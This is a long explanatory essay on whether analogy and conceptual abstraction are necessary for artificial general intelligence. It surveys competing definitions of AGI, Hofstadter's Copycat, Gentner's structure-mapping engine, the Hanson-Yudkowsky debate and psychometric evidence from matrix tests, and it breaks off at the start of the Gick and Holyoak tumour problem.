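# Whether analogy and conceptual abstraction are necessary for artificial general intelligence

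## What does it mean to say that general intelligence needs analogy and abstraction?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. Many AI programs are narrow. For example, a program built to play chess cannot read handwriting. An AGI would handle many kinds of problems, including kinds its builders never thought of. Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI, and they disagree even more about what a machine would need to qualify.

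One long-standing claim is that an artificial general intelligence would need to make analogies and form abstract concepts, because that is how people cope with unfamiliar situations. The rival claim is that general intelligence is defined by what a system can do. On that view, analogy and abstraction are one way humans achieve it, or a by-product that will appear once a machine has learned enough. The ambition behind the first claim dates from the start of the field. In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, John McCarthy and colleagues hoped to make machines "form abstractions and concepts", as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

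### Analogy, abstraction and blending

Making an analogy means seeing that two situations share a pattern of relations and using one to draw conclusions about the other. Mitchell's everyday example is the reply "the same thing happened to me". Suppose a friend tells you that she missed her train stop because she was deep in a novel, and you remember letting a pan boil dry while you were on the phone. Few details of the two stories match, but in both, attention to one thing kept someone from noticing another. If a kitchen timer stopped you from burning pans, you can infer that a phone alarm might stop her from missing her stop.

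Conceptual abstraction means forming a general idea that keeps what several cases share and drops their details, so that it applies to new cases. Mitchell's example is "bridge". People learn the word from structures over rivers, but they easily understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song or an effort to bridge the gender gap, because each joins two sides. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) quotes the psychologists Gentner and Hoyos, who define abstraction as "decreasing the specificity (and thereby increasing the scope) of a concept".

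Conceptual blending combines parts of two ideas into a third that has properties neither had. A houseboat, for example, combines a house's kitchen, bedroom and postal address with a boat's hull and mooring. Its owner can move to another town without packing, which neither an ordinary house nor an ordinary boat allows.

These abilities build on one another. An analogy between cases can yield an abstraction. Comparing the train story with the pan story, for example, may give you a general idea, such as "too absorbed to notice", that will fit a third story you haven't heard yet. A blend then uses a shared abstraction to make something new. House and boat can merge because both are enclosed structures that shelter people in some fixed or movable place. What they have in common determines which parts correspond, so the mooring replaces the plot of land and the resident replaces the sailor.

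Researchers disagree about how closely analogy and abstraction are connected. Mitchell holds that analogy drives abstraction. Gentner's 1983 theory treated abstraction as a kind of similarity separate from analogy, but her later papers made it part of analogical reasoning. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, list abstraction and analogy as operations of thought, along with composition, which combines existing concepts into larger ones and is the closest operation on their list to blending. They add that these "are not independent modules", since each may depend on the others.

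If abstraction always comes from analogy, then any proof that general intelligence needs abstraction also proves that it needs analogy. Otherwise, general intelligence might need only abstraction. A child who learns from a definition that a prime is a number greater than one with no divisors except itself and one seems to gain an abstract concept without comparing any cases. A defender of analogy would answer that she understands the definition only by relating it to numbers and divisions she already knows.

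### What counts as general intelligence

Whether AGI needs abstraction also depends on what one means by AGI, and the main definitions treat abstraction quite differently.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, based on what ten psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward, so a game, a puzzle or an exam can be one. Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its success across all environments, giving more weight to simple ones.

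Legg and Hutter deliberately do not mention abstraction in this definition. They discuss a statement by 52 experts that included the ability to "think abstractly" in intelligence, and reply that such capacities are implicit in their own definition, because people who lacked any of them would cope with fewer environments. But they treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, and some agents may have capacities that no human has. They also object that the psychologist Lewis Terman's definition of intelligence, the ability to carry on abstract thinking, only moves the problem, since someone must then define abstract thinking.

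*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, the amount of practice it had and how much the tasks differ from that practice. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks success at tasks is the wrong measure because a developer can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying endless practice data. By his definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have foreseen, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents and measures machines against people, over the tasks that matter to people.

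In *ARC-AGI Series*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run competitions on his ARC-AGI puzzles, uses this idea to define AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. The foundation considers a popular alternative definition, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, to be a useful goal but a poor measure of intelligence.

Chollet's formal definition also omits the word "abstraction", but the idea appears in closely related writing. ARC Prize lists the ability to acquire abstractions among the prerequisites for an intelligence that could speed up innovation. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet calls the acquisition and recombination of abstractions the essence of intelligence, and on a personal web page Chollet explains "autonomous abstraction" as meaning general intelligence. These statements amount to a theory about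 where learning efficiency comes from, and a reader could accept the definition but doubt the theory.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) explicitly includes abstraction in its definition. It counts a system as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results by finding which scores rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad domains from the theory, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, and gives each ten points out of a hundred.

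*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) notes that in the underlying theory, abstraction is a core part of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems for which one has no learned method. The corresponding domain in the AGI score is On-the-Spot Reasoning, where induction, or discovering the rule behind some phenomenon, is worth four points. Hendrycks and colleagues place the abstract reasoning of the ARC puzzles in the same domain, but analogy has no entry of its own.

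A system incapable of induction could therefore score 96 and still fall short of AGI, which is set at 100. The paper warns that such totals can mislead, giving the example of a system that scores 90 overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and so would suffer from a kind of amnesia.

### Three readings of "necessary"

The claim that general intelligence needs analogy or abstraction can be about the meaning of a word, about all possible minds, or about how to build a machine.

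Analogy is necessary by definition if we would not call a system generally intelligent without it, whatever else the system could do. Ng (2025) takes this approach explicitly in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, adopting "a certain property of analogy" as the foundation. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. For example, an intelligent system shown a horse as a means of transport might produce a car.

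The formal version uses a family of tests to compare the given set with the generated set. The system counts as intelligent about that concept, within a tolerance ε, if no test gives the two sets overall scores that differ by more than ε. Experiments cannot refute a definition like this, so one can only ask whether it captures what people care about.

Analogy is necessary in function if every system that performs generally must do something equivalent to analogy, however it works inside. This is a claim about the world, and it needs an argument that covers machines as well as people. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson describe what such an argument would look like in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, where they complain that cognitive science mostly reports what humans do, while a builder of general systems wants to know what every intelligent system should do, and why. A single general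 system that worked without anything like analogy would refute the functional claim.

Analogy is necessary as a component if general learning will not produce it and designers must build it in as a distinct mechanism. Evidence on this claim comes from trained systems. Mitchell came close to this position in 2021 in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*. She said that some people expected neural networks such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting system, to learn to abstract if given enough data, but she did not. She did not prescribe a special module for analogy, and suggested that researchers would have to combine several existing approaches in a way nobody had yet worked out.

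Later work on language models complicates that doubt. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had to turn the made-up adjective "friquish" into a noun. Similarity to known words such as "selfish" explained its answer, "friquishness", better than a grammatical rule did. The review concludes that language models generalise mainly by analogy to stored examples, though they don't seem to form the abstract store of word types that people have. Matching a new word to a similar known one is a limited kind of analogy, because it can rely on surface form alone, but the model did it without its designers having built in a mechanism for it.

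Someone can accept one of these readings and reject the others. Imagine an engineer who trains a large network with no special machinery for analogy and finds that it solves analogy problems unlike any in its training data. She gives up the component reading. She may well keep the functional reading, if the network seems to her to handle unfamiliar problems only by relating them to familiar ones and she expects the same of any machine with limited memory. She may also reject the definitional reading. If a machine handled every new problem by some wholly different means, she would call it generally intelligent and admit that the functional reading was wrong.

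### Sufficiency, process and product

An ability is necessary for general intelligence if nothing can be generally intelligent without it, and sufficient if anything that has it is generally intelligent. In the 1960s, Evans's program ANALOGY solved geometric analogies of the kind found in intelligence tests but could do nothing else. Skill at analogy problems is therefore not sufficient for general intelligence, but it may still be necessary.

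The opposite mistake is to infer that an ability is necessary because people use it. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell observed that human chess playing involves planning, learning and redefining the situation. Many researchers assumed that a chess machine would need such general abilities too, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by searching through moves. Chollet concludes that general abilities are sufficient for mastering chess but not necessary.

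Anyone who argues that all general systems need analogy because humans use it has to explain why the chess case will not repeat itself. Chollet answers that chess was a single task, fixed in advance, and that any such task has a shortcut, but that nobody can prepare one for unforeseen tasks.

A last distinction is between a process and its product. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses convincingly without thinking, by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter do not care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of environments. Chollet does care, because he sees skill as only the output of intelligence. He considers a program that encodes its engineer's solution no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

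Ng's view is closer to Legg and Hutter's, since he allows that a system relying on memorised examples can qualify as long as its outputs fit the concept. So even someone who defines intelligence as analogy may require only the outputs that analogy would produce. *PotARCin* (2026) tries to test for the difference between producing those outputs and making the analogy. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. PotARCin checks whether a system that gets the grid right can also reuse the rule in closely related applications.

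### Who holds what

Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander take the most demanding position, that there are no concepts without analogies and no thought without concepts. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogical reasoning, builds on their view. Mitchell regards analogy as a basic mechanism of thought that machines will need to handle situations outside their training. Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation treat abstraction as central because it lets a learner gain much skill from little experience. Ng defines intelligence by a property of analogy. Cao and Yang ask for more than analogy or abstraction, since they find it hard to call a system generally intelligent if it cannot innovate on its own.

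Others set weaker requirements. Hendrycks and colleagues count abstract reasoning as one of many human abilities an AGI must match. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson would require a human trait in machines only if there is a reason for every intelligent system to have it. Proponents of scaling, whom Mitchell and Chollet were both arguing against, expect abstraction to emerge from bigger models and more data without anyone building it in. Legg and Hutter require no particular ability and would accept any agent that succeeds widely enough.

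## Why do some researchers call analogy the core of thought?

In his 2001 essay *Analogy as the Core of Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people make an analogy whenever they recognise anything, and that thinking consists almost entirely of making analogies. Psychologists have usually studied analogy as a special kind of reasoning that people use occasionally, for instance to solve a puzzle by recalling a similar one, and Hofstadter thinks this greatly understates its role. If his claim holds for all thought, and not only human thought, a machine without analogy could not think.

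### From recognising a duck to thinking

The argument begins with perception. Millions of points of light fall on the retina, and the person ends up with a concept, such as "duck" or "Victorian house". Hofstadter describes perceiving as triggering a category already in memory, and he thinks abstract situations trigger categories in the same way. For example, someone reads that one group has violently driven another out of a region, and the phrase "ethnic cleansing" comes to mind although the article never uses it. The phrase would also have come to mind if she had heard the article read aloud or read it in Braille.

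To recognize something as a duck or an expulsion, a person has to match it with something in memory that differs from it in countless ways. This duck is a little browner than other ducks, and this expulsion has its own causes and victims. Hofstadter calls this inexact matching analogy-making, and asks how anyone could deny it. Most of the disagreement over his thesis is about whether such matching should count as analogy.

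Hofstadter argues that a concept is "a package of analogies", because people extend it by likening new situations to old ones. The word "shadow" can mean a dark patch on the ground, but people also speak of the rain shadow of a mountain range, and of a girl who swims for her school in the shadow of her mother, an Olympic swimmer. Hofstadter adds cases with no settled name, such as the green circle under a tree after a snowfall, which one could call a snow shadow.

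A concept need not have a name, and it can cover a single event. Hofstadter once waited at the tip of a long pier in a Danish fishing village, hoping that a friend arriving by train would spot him there, which was a more romantic way to meet than bumping into each other in the streets. Some fifteen years later, he was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. The obvious arrangements had failed, and he was hoping for a word that began with a silent k. Just as he realised that this clever idea would probably fail too, he remembered the pier. In both situations he had chosen an attractive long shot over the ordinary course and was slowly losing faith in it.

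Hofstadter thinks thought in general moves in a loop. A memory comes from long-term into short-term memory, where the person unpacks some of its parts. The way she sees one of those parts triggers another memory, which she unpacks in turn. Goals influence this loop because each person's perception is biased. People keep trying to see the world in terms of their favourite ideas, and look again when what they see makes them uncomfortable. Hofstadter compares everyday thought to a stroll through memory and denies that it resembles problem-solving.

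Hofstadter expanded the argument into a book, *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), with the psychologist Emmanuel Sander. In a passage quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's review, they explain that the matching lets people infer things they cannot see. Someone who sees a dog, for example, can infer that it may bite and that it has a heart and two lungs. Without a constant supply of such inferences, they write, people would be helpless.

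The dog passage comes closest to an argument about every possible mind, since any agent that must act on what it cannot observe has to generalise from what it already knows. This is a good argument that a general system must generalise, but a weaker one that it must do so by matching new things to remembered ones, because a machine could instead store the rule that all dogs have lungs. Hofstadter and Sander can reply that the machine must still recognise the animal as a dog before it can use the rule, but their argument then depends entirely on whether recognition requires analogy.

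### How Copycat gets from xyz to wyz

Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell turned some of these ideas into a computer program, Copycat, between 1983 and 1990. It works on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?" The alphabet is small enough for a program to know all of it. Hofstadter's group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, says in its *FARG Research Overview* that it designs such microworlds to bring out the subtlest parts of analogy-making.

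Copycat has three main parts. The Workspace holds the three strings and whatever structure the program has found in them so far. The Slipnet is a network of concepts, such as "successor", "predecessor", "leftmost", "first" and "opposite", with links between related ones. Codelets are small pieces of code that each do one minor job, such as checking whether two neighbouring letters are consecutive in the alphabet. The program chooses the next codelet to run at random, with a bias towards those that look promising.

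A number called the temperature controls how much is left to chance. It is high while the structures in the Workspace fit together badly and falls as they improve. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) note in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* that each concept in the Slipnet has a "conceptual depth" that the designers set by hand, and that deep concepts give way to others less easily than shallow ones.

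On the puzzle about xyz, a successful run goes roughly as follows.

1. Codelets find that b is the successor of a, and c of b, and group abc as a rising run. They find the same in xyz. Each find makes the concept "successor" more active in the Slipnet, and this sends out more codelets to look for successors.
2. Other codelets compare abc with abd and propose a rule: replace the rightmost letter by its successor.
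3. Codelets pair up the letters of abc and xyz. The obvious pairing is a with x, b with y and c with z, since c and z are both rightmost.
4. The program applies the rule and fails. It would have to replace z by its successor, and Copycat's alphabet does not start again at a. The temperature jumps, codelets break up some of the structures, and z draws more attention.
5. Copycat's Slipnet contains the fact that z is the last letter of the alphabet. "Last" has a link to "first", and a is the first letter. A codelet now proposes pairing a with z, although one stands on the left of its string and the other on the right.
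6. The pairing requires concept slippage, the replacement of one concept by a related one under pressure from the problem. "First" slips to "last", and "leftmost" to "rightmost". Both are swaps of opposites, which activates the concept "opposite" and makes it easier for "successor" to slip to "predecessor". The program now reads xyz from right to left, as a falling run that mirrors abc.
7. Copycat translates the rule by the same swaps. "Replace the rightmost letter by its successor" becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", so x becomes w and the answer is wyz.

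Copycat's answers vary from run to run because of chance. On most runs it gives xyd, using the duller rule that the last letter turns into d. It gives wyz much less often, but those runs end at a lower temperature, so wyz is the better answer by the program's own measure.

Hofstadter has compared Copycat's discovery of wyz to a conceptual revolution in science. The program revises its description of xyz when the first one fails, and scientists also revise their descriptions, but Copycat works on a much smaller scale. According to Forbus and colleagues, it knows 26 letters and five numbers, has 24 kinds of codelet, and can make only the 41 slippages its designers allowed.

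### Gentner's account of the atom and the solar system

The psychologist Dedre Gentner published the main rival account, structure mapping, in 1983. In this account, people make an analogy by lining up the relations in two situations while ignoring what the things in them look like. Her standard example is the comparison of the atom with the solar system, which people know better and use to draw conclusions about the atom.

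Suppose a student knows the facts in the left-hand column of the table below. She also knows that an atom has a heavy nucleus that attracts a light electron, but not how the electron moves.

| Solar system | Atom | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | | Dropped: a feature of one object |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | | Dropped: a relation that connects to nothing else |
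| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron | Matched |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | The nucleus is more massive than the electron | Matched |
| The attraction and the difference in mass make the planet revolve around the sun | The attraction and the difference in mass make the electron revolve around the nucleus | Carried over as a guess |

Forbus and colleagues set out the rules that produce this result. Each object in one situation may correspond to at most one in the other. If two statements correspond, the things they are about must correspond too, so matching the two attractions also matches the sun to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. When several mappings satisfy both rules, people prefer the one that preserves a connected system of relations. That mapping omits the sun's heat because nothing else in the student's account depends on it.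 It keeps attraction and mass because a causal relation connects them to the planet's motion.

The same preference explains why analogies are useful. Once the student has matched most of a connected system, she can copy the missing part across. The result is a conjecture, and here only a partly good one, since physicists later gave up the idea that electrons travel in neat orbits.

Forbus, Gentner and Brian Falkenhainer built the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program based on this theory. It takes two lists of statements, first pairs any statements that use the same relation, and then throws out pairings that break the theory's rules. It merges the remaining pairs into one or a few overall mappings, scores them, and proposes inferences. It can therefore start without being told what the analogy is for.

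### The dispute over mapping and perception

The example shows a weakness in SME. The sun attracts the planet by gravity and the nucleus attracts the electron by electrical force, but the two statements match because somebody chose to write "attracts" in both. If that person had written "pulls by gravity" and "pulls by electric charge", the program would have needed another way to detect the similarity.

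In a 1992 paper, David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter made this kind of objection to most computer models of analogy. They argued that people had already removed nearly everything irrelevant from the short lists these programs received, and that deciding what is relevant is the larger part of making an analogy. They also argued that people build up their description of a situation while comparing it with something else, so perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle. They offered Copycat as a model of how to do both at once, since it works out its description of xyz while looking for a match.

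Forbus and colleagues answered that two processes can be distinct even if they depend on each other, as breathing and blood circulation do. They described an experiment in which people compared a drawing of a simple creature that had three clear prongs and one doubtful bump with drawings of other creatures. People said it had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged creature, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. This shows that comparison changes what people see, but a system could produce the same effect by repeatedly making a rough description, comparing it, and using the result to look again.

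Falkenhainer had already written a program, Phineas, that worked in such a cycle. Phineas had no theory of heat. It received a description of how temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick in cold water, searched its store of explained cases, and found one in which liquid flows through a pipe between two containers until the pressures are equal. SME matched temperature with pressure, and Phineas proposed a new process in which something flows from the brick to the water. To find what corresponded to the pipe, it used its general knowledge that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an object in a liquid touches the liquid. Finally, it ran a simulation to test whether the new theory reproduced the temperatures.

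Phineas is a counterexample to the claim that a separate mapping program can never take part in building descriptions. The 1998 reply by Forbus and colleagues also made the same complaint about Copycat, noting that people had set the links and depths in its Slipnet by hand, choosing values that gave appealing answers. Copycat could not learn or retrieve an earlier case. Forbus and colleagues then asked what "Mercury, Venus, Earth" becomes if abc becomes abd. Given the order of the letters and the distances of the planets from the sun, SME could line up the two orderings and choose "Mercury, Venus, Mars". Copycat could do so only if someone had programmed in advance that "closer to the sun" may slip to "earlier in the alphabet".

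The larger complaint of Chalmers, French and Hofstadter still holds despite this. Phineas started with a description in terms of temperatures, objects and changes, and a vocabulary of 174 relations that people had written for reasoning about physics. It never had to look at a brick and decide that temperature mattered. Copycat did not start from raw input either, since it received letters as letters, without shapes. Choosing the terms of the description is a large part of building a general system, and in the 1990s neither side had a program that did it from raw experience.

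### Does analogy require symbols?

Nearly twenty years later, Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) took the argument further in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*. They argue that analogy is central to human thought and works on relations, including relations between relations. They conclude that nobody can explain human thought without structured symbols, meaning descriptions that state explicitly which things stand in which relation. They were arguing against researchers who thought neural networks would suffice. A neural network represents a thing by a long list of numbers and contains no explicit statement such as "the sun attracts the planet".

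The positive evidence comes from a family of programs built around SME. One turns digital drawings into descriptions such as "the square is inside the circle", which automates some of the work people did for earlier programs. It scored better than most adult Americans on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of fluid intelligence that involves finding the missing pattern in a grid. Another program learned to judge whether statements such as "Barack Obama's nationality is USA" were plausible. Forbus and colleagues report that it matched the best systems of the day, which used lists of numbers, after learning from orders of magnitude fewer examples.

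Some of their arguments against neural networks have held up poorly. They doubted that networks could scale to a human vocabulary of concepts, and objected that adding a new word would mean repeating the training, though they called it an open question whether networks would overcome these problems. Today's language models are neural networks with enormous vocabularies, and the model that turned "friquish" into "friquishness" handled a made-up word without retraining.

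The criticism that neural networks need too much data has held up better. Forbus and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears between 13 and 45 million words from her family by the age of four, while developers now train language models on trillions. That difference counts against the networks if intelligence is defined as efficient learning, as Chollet defines it, but it doesn't matter if intelligence is defined by performance.

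The argument is also better evidence that a general system must be able to handle relations than that engineers must build symbols into it. If analogy is indispensable and always works on relations, a general system must keep track of what attracts what, and not confuse "the sun attracts the planet" with an unordered list of "sun", "planet" and "attracts". But it might do this with patterns of numbers that nobody designed for the purpose. Forbus and colleagues themselves mention researchers who try to make networks behave as if they had symbols.

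### If all recognition is analogy, is the claim empty?

Hofstadter's Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition describes a continuum from recognising the colour red, through recognising a mess in the back of a car, to recognising the irony when a surgeon is dying of the disease she used to cure. The group counts all of these as analogy-making, which it thinks happens many times a second. Critics can object that Hofstadter makes analogy central to thought only by defining it so broadly.

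On such a broad definition, a spam filter makes analogies when it inexactly matches new messages with patterns from old ones, and so does a supermarket camera that tells lemons from limes. Neither is a general intelligence. This does not contradict Hofstadter, because an ability can be necessary without being sufficient. But his claim then offers little to an engineer, because it amounts to saying that an AGI must recognise things, which she already knows. Forbus and colleagues similarly called the idea of analogy as perception an attractive metaphor, but too vague to be useful as a technical proposal.

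The claim is more substantive under an ordinary definition of analogy, but also harder to believe. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an analogy as a comparison of two things, or two sets of things, that highlights how they seem alike. Someone who sees that a traffic light is red does not seem to be comparing two things. Hofstadter and Sander's own definition, also quoted in The Brooklyn Rail, has the same problem. They describe analogy as using past experience to illuminate unfamiliar things "belonging to another domain", but today's dog and yesterday's dog belong to the same domain.

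Hofstadter answers the charge of emptiness by likening his essay to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which contributed to science mostly by getting readers to see familiar facts in a new way. He admits that his view may claim too much, and expects that, like other good ideas, it will eventually turn out to apply more narrowly. This defends the thesis as a source of ideas, but it does not establish what an AGI must have.

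A better defence is that the claim of a continuum from recognising colours to recognising irony is factual and could have been false. Brains could have used one mechanism for colours and an unrelated one for irony. They could also have stored single events differently from general concepts, whereas Hofstadter's group holds that the two do not differ. As evidence that people find words by matching, Hofstadter points to slips of the tongue. One speaker blends "easygoing" and "happy-go-lucky" into "easy-go-lucky", and another promises to "pull no stops unturned". Such slips make it likely that several stored phrases compete, below awareness, to fit the situation. They are much weaker evidence of how the competition works, or of whether the same process could recognise a colour.

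Gentner's theory suggests a narrower version of the claim, in which a system makes an analogy when it lines up relations and uses the match to draw a conclusion. A simple spam filter counts words, so it can miss that an offer of an unclaimed inheritance and an offer of a lottery prize are the same trick if the two messages share few words. The reader who thought of ethnic cleansing matched who was doing what to whom, and could go on to infer that the victims would not be allowed home. Under this definition, seeing red no longer counts as analogy, so analogy no longer covers all of thought. Whether every general system must make analogies then becomes a real question, because the answer could conceivably be no.

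Even then, a claim about human thought does not automatically apply to machines. Hofstadter's Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition says it does not regard its work as artificial intelligence research. It builds programs to understand human minds, and is delighted when the programs make clumsy, stupid errors. Anyone who cites Hofstadter to show that an AGI needs analogy also has to explain why other minds must resemble ours in this respect.

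### Analogy, abstraction or causal models?

Even if people make analogies all the time, analogy may not be a good way to find things out. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2008, when they debated what would happen if an AI began to improve itself. Hanson thought that earlier accelerations in growth, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, were a useful guide. Yudkowsky thought they were too different to be much help.

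Hanson (2008), in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, says that an abstraction neglects some details to emphasise others, and that the right one depends on the purpose. Working out how hard a hammer hits requires knowing its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. To see why one should not hold it up in a thunderstorm, it is enough to know that it is long and conducts electricity. A hammer and a mask with the same texture and colours are alike to someone choosing a wall decoration, but that likeness does not help in estimating how burdensome they would be to carry in a toolkit. Hanson uses "analogising" to mean guessing from features that are commonly interesting, which people settle for when they cannot find the relevant abstraction.

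Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which describes an abstraction as a boundary around a set of things that one can draw by noticing similarities or by reasoning about causes. A person may predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock because other humans have. Or she may know enough about his body to predict that coniine, a substance in hemlock, will disrupt the junction between his nerves and muscles, even if she has never seen it happen. The causal prediction is more informative because it would also tell her what to expect of a creature with different nerves. Yudkowsky objects that grouping farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading assumes most of what Hanson wanted to prove.

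Yudkowsky later added, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, that one can always find a past event that resembles the outcome. People would compare a sudden AI takeoff in one place to the origin of life, and a speedup in growth everywhere to the invention of agriculture. He preferred to rely on causal reasoning, even if it gave only weak and vague predictions.

In *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky ridiculed the hope that neural networks would be intelligent because they resemble the brain, and asked why one should not compare them to an earthworm's brain instead. Neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems, so the people who followed the analogy were looking in the right place. Yudkowsky still had a point, because the resemblance alone was no reason to expect a human's intelligence rather than a worm's. A reader of that post suggested using analogies to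 generate guesses without assuming the guesses are correct, which seems the fairest verdict.

Causal reasoning depends on analogy, in Hofstadter's broad sense of the word, but only because it depends on recognition, which depends on analogy. Yudkowsky's chemist has to recognise coniine as an organic molecule like others whose behaviour she knows, and Socrates's nerves as nerves. Yudkowsky grants that people use old category boundaries to help draw new ones, and that the visual cortex already sorts scenes into shapes and categories.

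Analogies between distant domains depend on causal knowledge. A student who compares the atom with the solar system keeps attraction and ignores the sun's colour because she knows that attraction makes the planets revolve. If she knew nothing about causes in either domain, she would have no reason to prefer one similarity to the other. The program Phineas needed both analogy and causal reasoning. It had no theory of heat, so it borrowed a causal account of flowing liquid, then used a causal simulation to test whether that account was adequate.

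Hanson's criticism was that people turn to analogy when they lack the relevant abstractions. But a general system would often lack them too, because people want it to solve problems that nobody has prepared it for. It could run experiments or test causal hypotheses one by one instead of borrowing from an old case. That might be quick for a problem involving a brick and a bucket of water, but a new disease might involve any of thousands of substances in the body. A doctor who remembers a similar illness can start with a handful of hypotheses.

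## How much does human and animal intelligence depend on analogy?

If analogy is as central to thought as Hofstadter believes, people who are good at it should be good at other kinds of thinking too. A century of intelligence tests suggests that they are. It is less clear how often people use analogy outside tests, or whether a mind could do without it.

### Analogies in intelligence tests

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He attributed this to a general factor in intelligence, which he called g, and later described the reasoning it involves as the "eduction of relations and correlates". Educing a relation means seeing how two things are connected, and educing a correlate means finding the thing that stands in a given relation to another. The question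 "hot is to cold as high is to what?" requires both, since one must see that hot and cold are opposites and then find the opposite of high.

John Raven, who had studied under Spearman, published his Progressive Matrices in 1938 to measure this ability. In the advanced version, each problem is a three-by-three grid. Suppose the first row shows one, two and three circles, the second shows one, two and three squares, and the third shows one triangle, two triangles and a gap. The solver has to find the rule for how the patterns change along each row and pick three triangles from the options. Harder problems combine several such rules.

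In The MIT Press Reader's *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, the psychologist Keith Holyoak recalls that when Richard Snow's team compared results on a wide range of ability tests, some of the strongest correlations involved analogy tests, whether verbal, mathematical or spatial. Scores on matrix problems also predict scores on very different tests. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments*, a study of clinical patients, found a correlation of 0.65 between a version of Raven's matrices and a German vocabulary test, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correcting for measurement error raised it to 0.73.

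A matrix problem makes several demands at once, and the correlations do not show which of them matters. Chuderski (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, reviews experiments that removed the demands one at a time. Discovering the rule, the step that looks most like abstraction, mattered little. In one experiment, people took three tests of fluid intelligence, either one after another or with all the problems shuffled together. Those who took the tests one after another could learn each test's rules early and reuse them, while the others had to work out which rule applied each time. The unshuffled tests, which required less discovery, measured general intelligence better.

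In another series of experiments, people saw pairs such as "A > B", "C < B" and "C > D", and had to work out whether D was smaller than A. Scores correlated 0.55 with fluid intelligence. The researchers then made the task easier, until people only had to say whether they had seen "A > B" or "A < B", and the correlation was still 0.58. It disappeared only when people compared pairs of letters with no sign between them, such as "AB" and "BA".

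Chuderski concludes that fluid intelligence can amount to keeping a relation in mind accurately, with each thing in its proper role. On this view, people who do badly on Raven's matrices lose track of which thing has which role. The best support is a study in which three simple tasks of this kind together shared over 90% of their variance with standard tests, meaning that the two sets of tests ranked people in almost the same order.

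Other results are weaker. In *Effects of generating versus evaluating distant analogies on subsequent relational integration*, a 2026 study of 120 people, skill at combining relations correlated only 0.30 with fluid intelligence. Part of the difference arises because single tests are noisier than groups of tests. Li and Birney (2026), in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, conclude that combining relations matters only together with control over attention. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* lists other possible reasons why test scores correlate, including working memory, mental speed and the ability to break a problem into parts.

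Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence of what intelligence requires, because correlations measure differences between people. Marathon runners need lungs, but nearly all of them have two, so the number of lungs does not predict who wins. Rule discovery may likewise be indispensable and still explain few of the differences between people's scores. Conversely, skill with relations may separate good reasoners from bad ones because the human brain has trouble holding relations in mind. Chuderski cites models in which the brain links things to their roles by the timing of its rhythms, and the pattern becomes unstable at about three links. A computer can store thousands of such links without losing any, so something else probably limits its intelligence.

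### The general and the tumour

People taking an analogy test are told which two things to compare, but a doctor puzzled by a new disease has to think of a similar illness herself. People are surprisingly bad at finding such comparisons on their own.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength destroys only the tumour.

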